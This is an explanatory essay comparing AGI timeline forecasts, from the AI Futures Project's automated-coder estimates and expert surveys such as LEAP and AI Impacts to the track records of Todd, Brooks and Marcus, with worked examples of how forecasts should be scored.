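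The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group now forecasts several carefully defined milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

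Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to date this milestone. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A value of 1 means no help, so they assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The time left is then

months = doubling time × log₂((u at the milestone − 1)/(u today − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value.

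| Speed-up in August 2026 | Milestone if u − 1 doubles every 5 months | Milestone if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |

Programmers can easily misjudge how much AI helps them, and choosing the last row instead of the first changes the date by about two years or more. The group's published forecasts use a more detailed model, but that model also takes today's speed-up as an input.

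By November the group had moved its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

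Their biggest reason was METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given an under 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is still uncertain, so the new dates depend heavily on a single estimate.

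The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but the exact year in the latest update deserves little trust if a forecast can shift by more than a year in three months.

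### What the surveys asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics often cite this figure as the field's view of current methods.

The survey's wording is closer to the strict reading of "current methods". Someone who expected neural networks to reach AGI with the improvements researchers make every year could still have answered "unlikely". The survey also didn't say which approaches counted as current, at a time when reinforcement learning on reasoning was new. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that Francesca Rossi, a past president of the AAAI, drew the broader conclusion that AI needs structured reasoning as well as deep learning. She may be right, but doubts that scaling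 is enough are not evidence for any particular addition. The 76% figure also doesn't indicate when AGI might arrive.

Answers to surveys that do ask for dates depend heavily on wording. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

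The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as a person.

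The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. News stories tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the date is conditional. Multiplying the two answers gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050

and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

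The question also asked what a majority of the panel would agree on, which can differ from what each expert believes. A panellist might expect AGI in 2035 but think colleagues would argue about it until 2040. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised an earlier report after readers found that it had presented a question of this type incorrectly.

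| Forecaster | Made in | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in Ford's book | 2018 | AGI, with no agreed test | 50% by 2029 |
| Brooks, in Ford's book | 2018 | AGI, with no agreed test | 50% by 2200 |
| Mitchell | 2019 | Human-level AI | "Really, really far away" |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI with a model of the world | Years, "if not a decade" |
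| Chollet | 2025 | AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people | About 2030 |
| Effective Altruism Forum writer | 2025 | AI equal to people in data needs, reliability, adaptability and creativity | Under 0.1% by 2032 |
| Marcus | End of 2025 | AGI, not defined in the forecast | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
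| State of AI Report | October 2026 | Not defined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Different definitions cannot explain the largest gap among the recent forecasts. The AI Futures Project's standard is at least as demanding as LEAP's, yet the group thinks AI has about an even chance of meeting it before 2028. LEAP's panel answered months before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and before METR's report, so its members might give earlier dates now. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

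### Ability came sooner than most people expected

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with what he and others had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

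| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
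| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. The median respondent was wrong by 28 years about an event less than two years away. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

LEAP's experts were less far off. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, call it h, then over 15 years

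1 − (1 − h)¹⁵ = 0.6

so h is about 6% a year. An event with a 6% chance does sometimes happen, and this forecast would not look bad if it were the only miss. But the other misses in Todd's table were also on the slow side.

These misses are not independent, however. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate, and that his numbers often fell halfway between the two. The faster rate lasted, so anyone who bet on a return to the earlier one would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, and growth in revenue, because of that one misjudgement.

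Todd also says he misread low scores. On the kind of curve that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points next year will be far too low. People had made the same mistake before. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* records that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was out of date by the end of 2024, when o3 scored 24%.

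Superforecasters may have done worst because they applied habits that had worked for them on other questions. Most of them earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, where the safest guess is often that little will change. That guess fails when the quantity being forecast doubles several times during the forecast period.

Marcus's clearest mistake was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee that AI would soon succeed at hard mathematical problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", a remark Todd quotes beside the results of autumn 2026. Marcus can't excuse the mistake by pointing to slow adoption, because he was judging what AI would be able to do.

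### What the sceptics got right

Brooks's best predictions have been about machines that work in streets and homes. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, so he has already marked the prediction as correct. He has also marked as correct his predictions that robots would not carry packages into houses, or help old people wash and get out of bed, before 2028. He knows of no robot that can reliably do any of the care tasks.

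In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had considered them very pessimistic. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025, their share was under 8.5%.

His scoring makes this record look better than it is. In most of his predictions, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he counts as right even if it happens much later or never. Such predictions are impressive only when other people confidently expected the event sooner, as many companies did with driverless cars.

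Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but, in his view, are not what companies promised. Waymo is one example. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not carry passengers between arbitrary places in a major city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo appears to do that now. Brooks objects that remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, and that gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He describes the service fairly, but most passengers would probably say that the car drove itself.

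He grades himself more generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing, although he admits he had no idea what it would be. But when Ford asked him in 2018 whether deep learning meant neural networks trained with backpropagation, Brooks said yes, "but with lots of layers". Language models fit that description, so he was right that something big would come but wrong that it would go beyond deep learning.

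Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. AGI did not arrive that year, although Elon Musk and others had expected it, and agents did not become reliable. Nobody else graded the list, and words such as "reliable" leave room for judgement. Some of his conclusions were soon outdated. Shortly before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster, he wrote that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. He said he expected to be less accurate about 2026.

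Several prominent forecasts by AI's promoters have failed. As of September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled, and only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five famous claims are not a representative sample, but three of the four failures were about AI taking over people's work, while the success was about passing a test.

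Sceptics were also right that the economy would not change quickly. Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026. But most forecasters had expected this, including Todd, who had written that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. The lack of large effects is evidence against people who predicted mass unemployment by now, but little evidence against those who expected AI's abilities to improve quickly.

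### Why both records can be good

Brooks explains his own success by the different speeds at which things happen. New research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy each have their own pace, and he thinks people go wrong by assuming that one will keep up with another. The date at which a technology comes into wide use is

date of wide use = date of first ability + delay

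Todd's review mostly scores forecasts of when an ability will arrive, while Brooks's list mostly scores forecasts of when it will be widely used, which also depends on how long it takes to spread. If an ability arrives ten years earlier than expected but takes ten years longer to spread, a forecast of its arrival will be ten years too late, but a forecast of its wide use will be exactly right.

Waymo's trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows where such delays come from. During a power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first. So many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. A car that can nearly always handle a dark junction is impressive in a test, but a company with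 a thousand cars also has to plan for all the lights failing at once.

The split between ability and deployment doesn't fit every case. AI companies' revenue, which measures deployment, grew faster than superforecasters predicted. Many of the robots on Brooks's list are late because nobody can yet build one with the necessary ability. Software spreads quickly because a company can sell a better model to millions of customers the day it is released, whereas a taxi service needs cars, depots and permission in each city. Hardware can also spread fast when one company concentrates on it. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years, which Brooks did not foresee.

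A better rule from these records might be that forecasters underestimated AI at computer tasks with a clear result, while promoters overestimated it wherever it had to act in the physical world or replace a whole job. The models did well at the first kind of work and badly at the second.

### What a track record can show about AGI

The relevant track record depends on the definition of AGI. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and measures what a system can do, not how many companies use it, so Brooks's successful predictions about taxis and care robots are weak evidence about LEAP's date. Todd's evidence is more relevant, but LEAP's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, and many of those involve long projects and decisions that no benchmark in Todd's table tests. The 28 years by which researchers misjudged progress in mathematics therefore can't be subtracted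 from 2050.

Being right that AGI has not arrived yet is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose one forecaster had given AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2025 and another had given it no chance. When 2025 ended without it, the first had assigned 90% to what happened and the second 100%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust the second slightly more, by

1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

Nearly everyone in the table would have passed this test, including the AI Futures Project. Someone who predicts every year that general intelligence won't arrive that year will be right until it does.

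Surprising events are more useful for judging which forecaster to trust. If one person had given AI a 30% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by now and another had given it 7%, a solution should raise trust in the first from 50% to about 81%. That extra trust applies to forecasts about mathematics, and extends to the first person's AGI forecast only to the extent that both of that person's forecasts came from the same belief, such as a belief that progress in general would be fast.

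Extreme confidence needs especially strong support. One standard score for a forecast is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to what happened and lower scores are better. If AGI does not arrive by 2032, the Effective Altruism Forum writer's forecast of 0.1% will score better than a cautious 10%, but only by about 0.1. If AGI does arrive by then, the 0.1% forecast will score worse by 4.6. It therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance is below about 2%. The writer's argument that language models had made no discoveries could not justify that much certainty.

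The same caution applies to forecasts of 2027. The AI Futures Project did well to publish a detailed scenario that people could check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group put it at 70–90%. Very few forecasts from early 2025 came as close. But these estimates cover the part of the scenario in which people still do most of the research. The later part, in which AI improves itself and soon surpasses everyone at everything, describes a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, so accuracy on the earlier part is much weaker support for it.

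The State of AI Report has got 33 of its 69 graded forecasts right since 2018, or 48%. Most were about investments, chips, laws and particular research results, and skill at forecasting these is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Its prediction that an agent will halve its failure rate through a month of work comes due in 2027, as do Marcus's bet with Brundage and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher. Unlike "AGI 2027," these can succeed or fail in ways that both sides would recognise.
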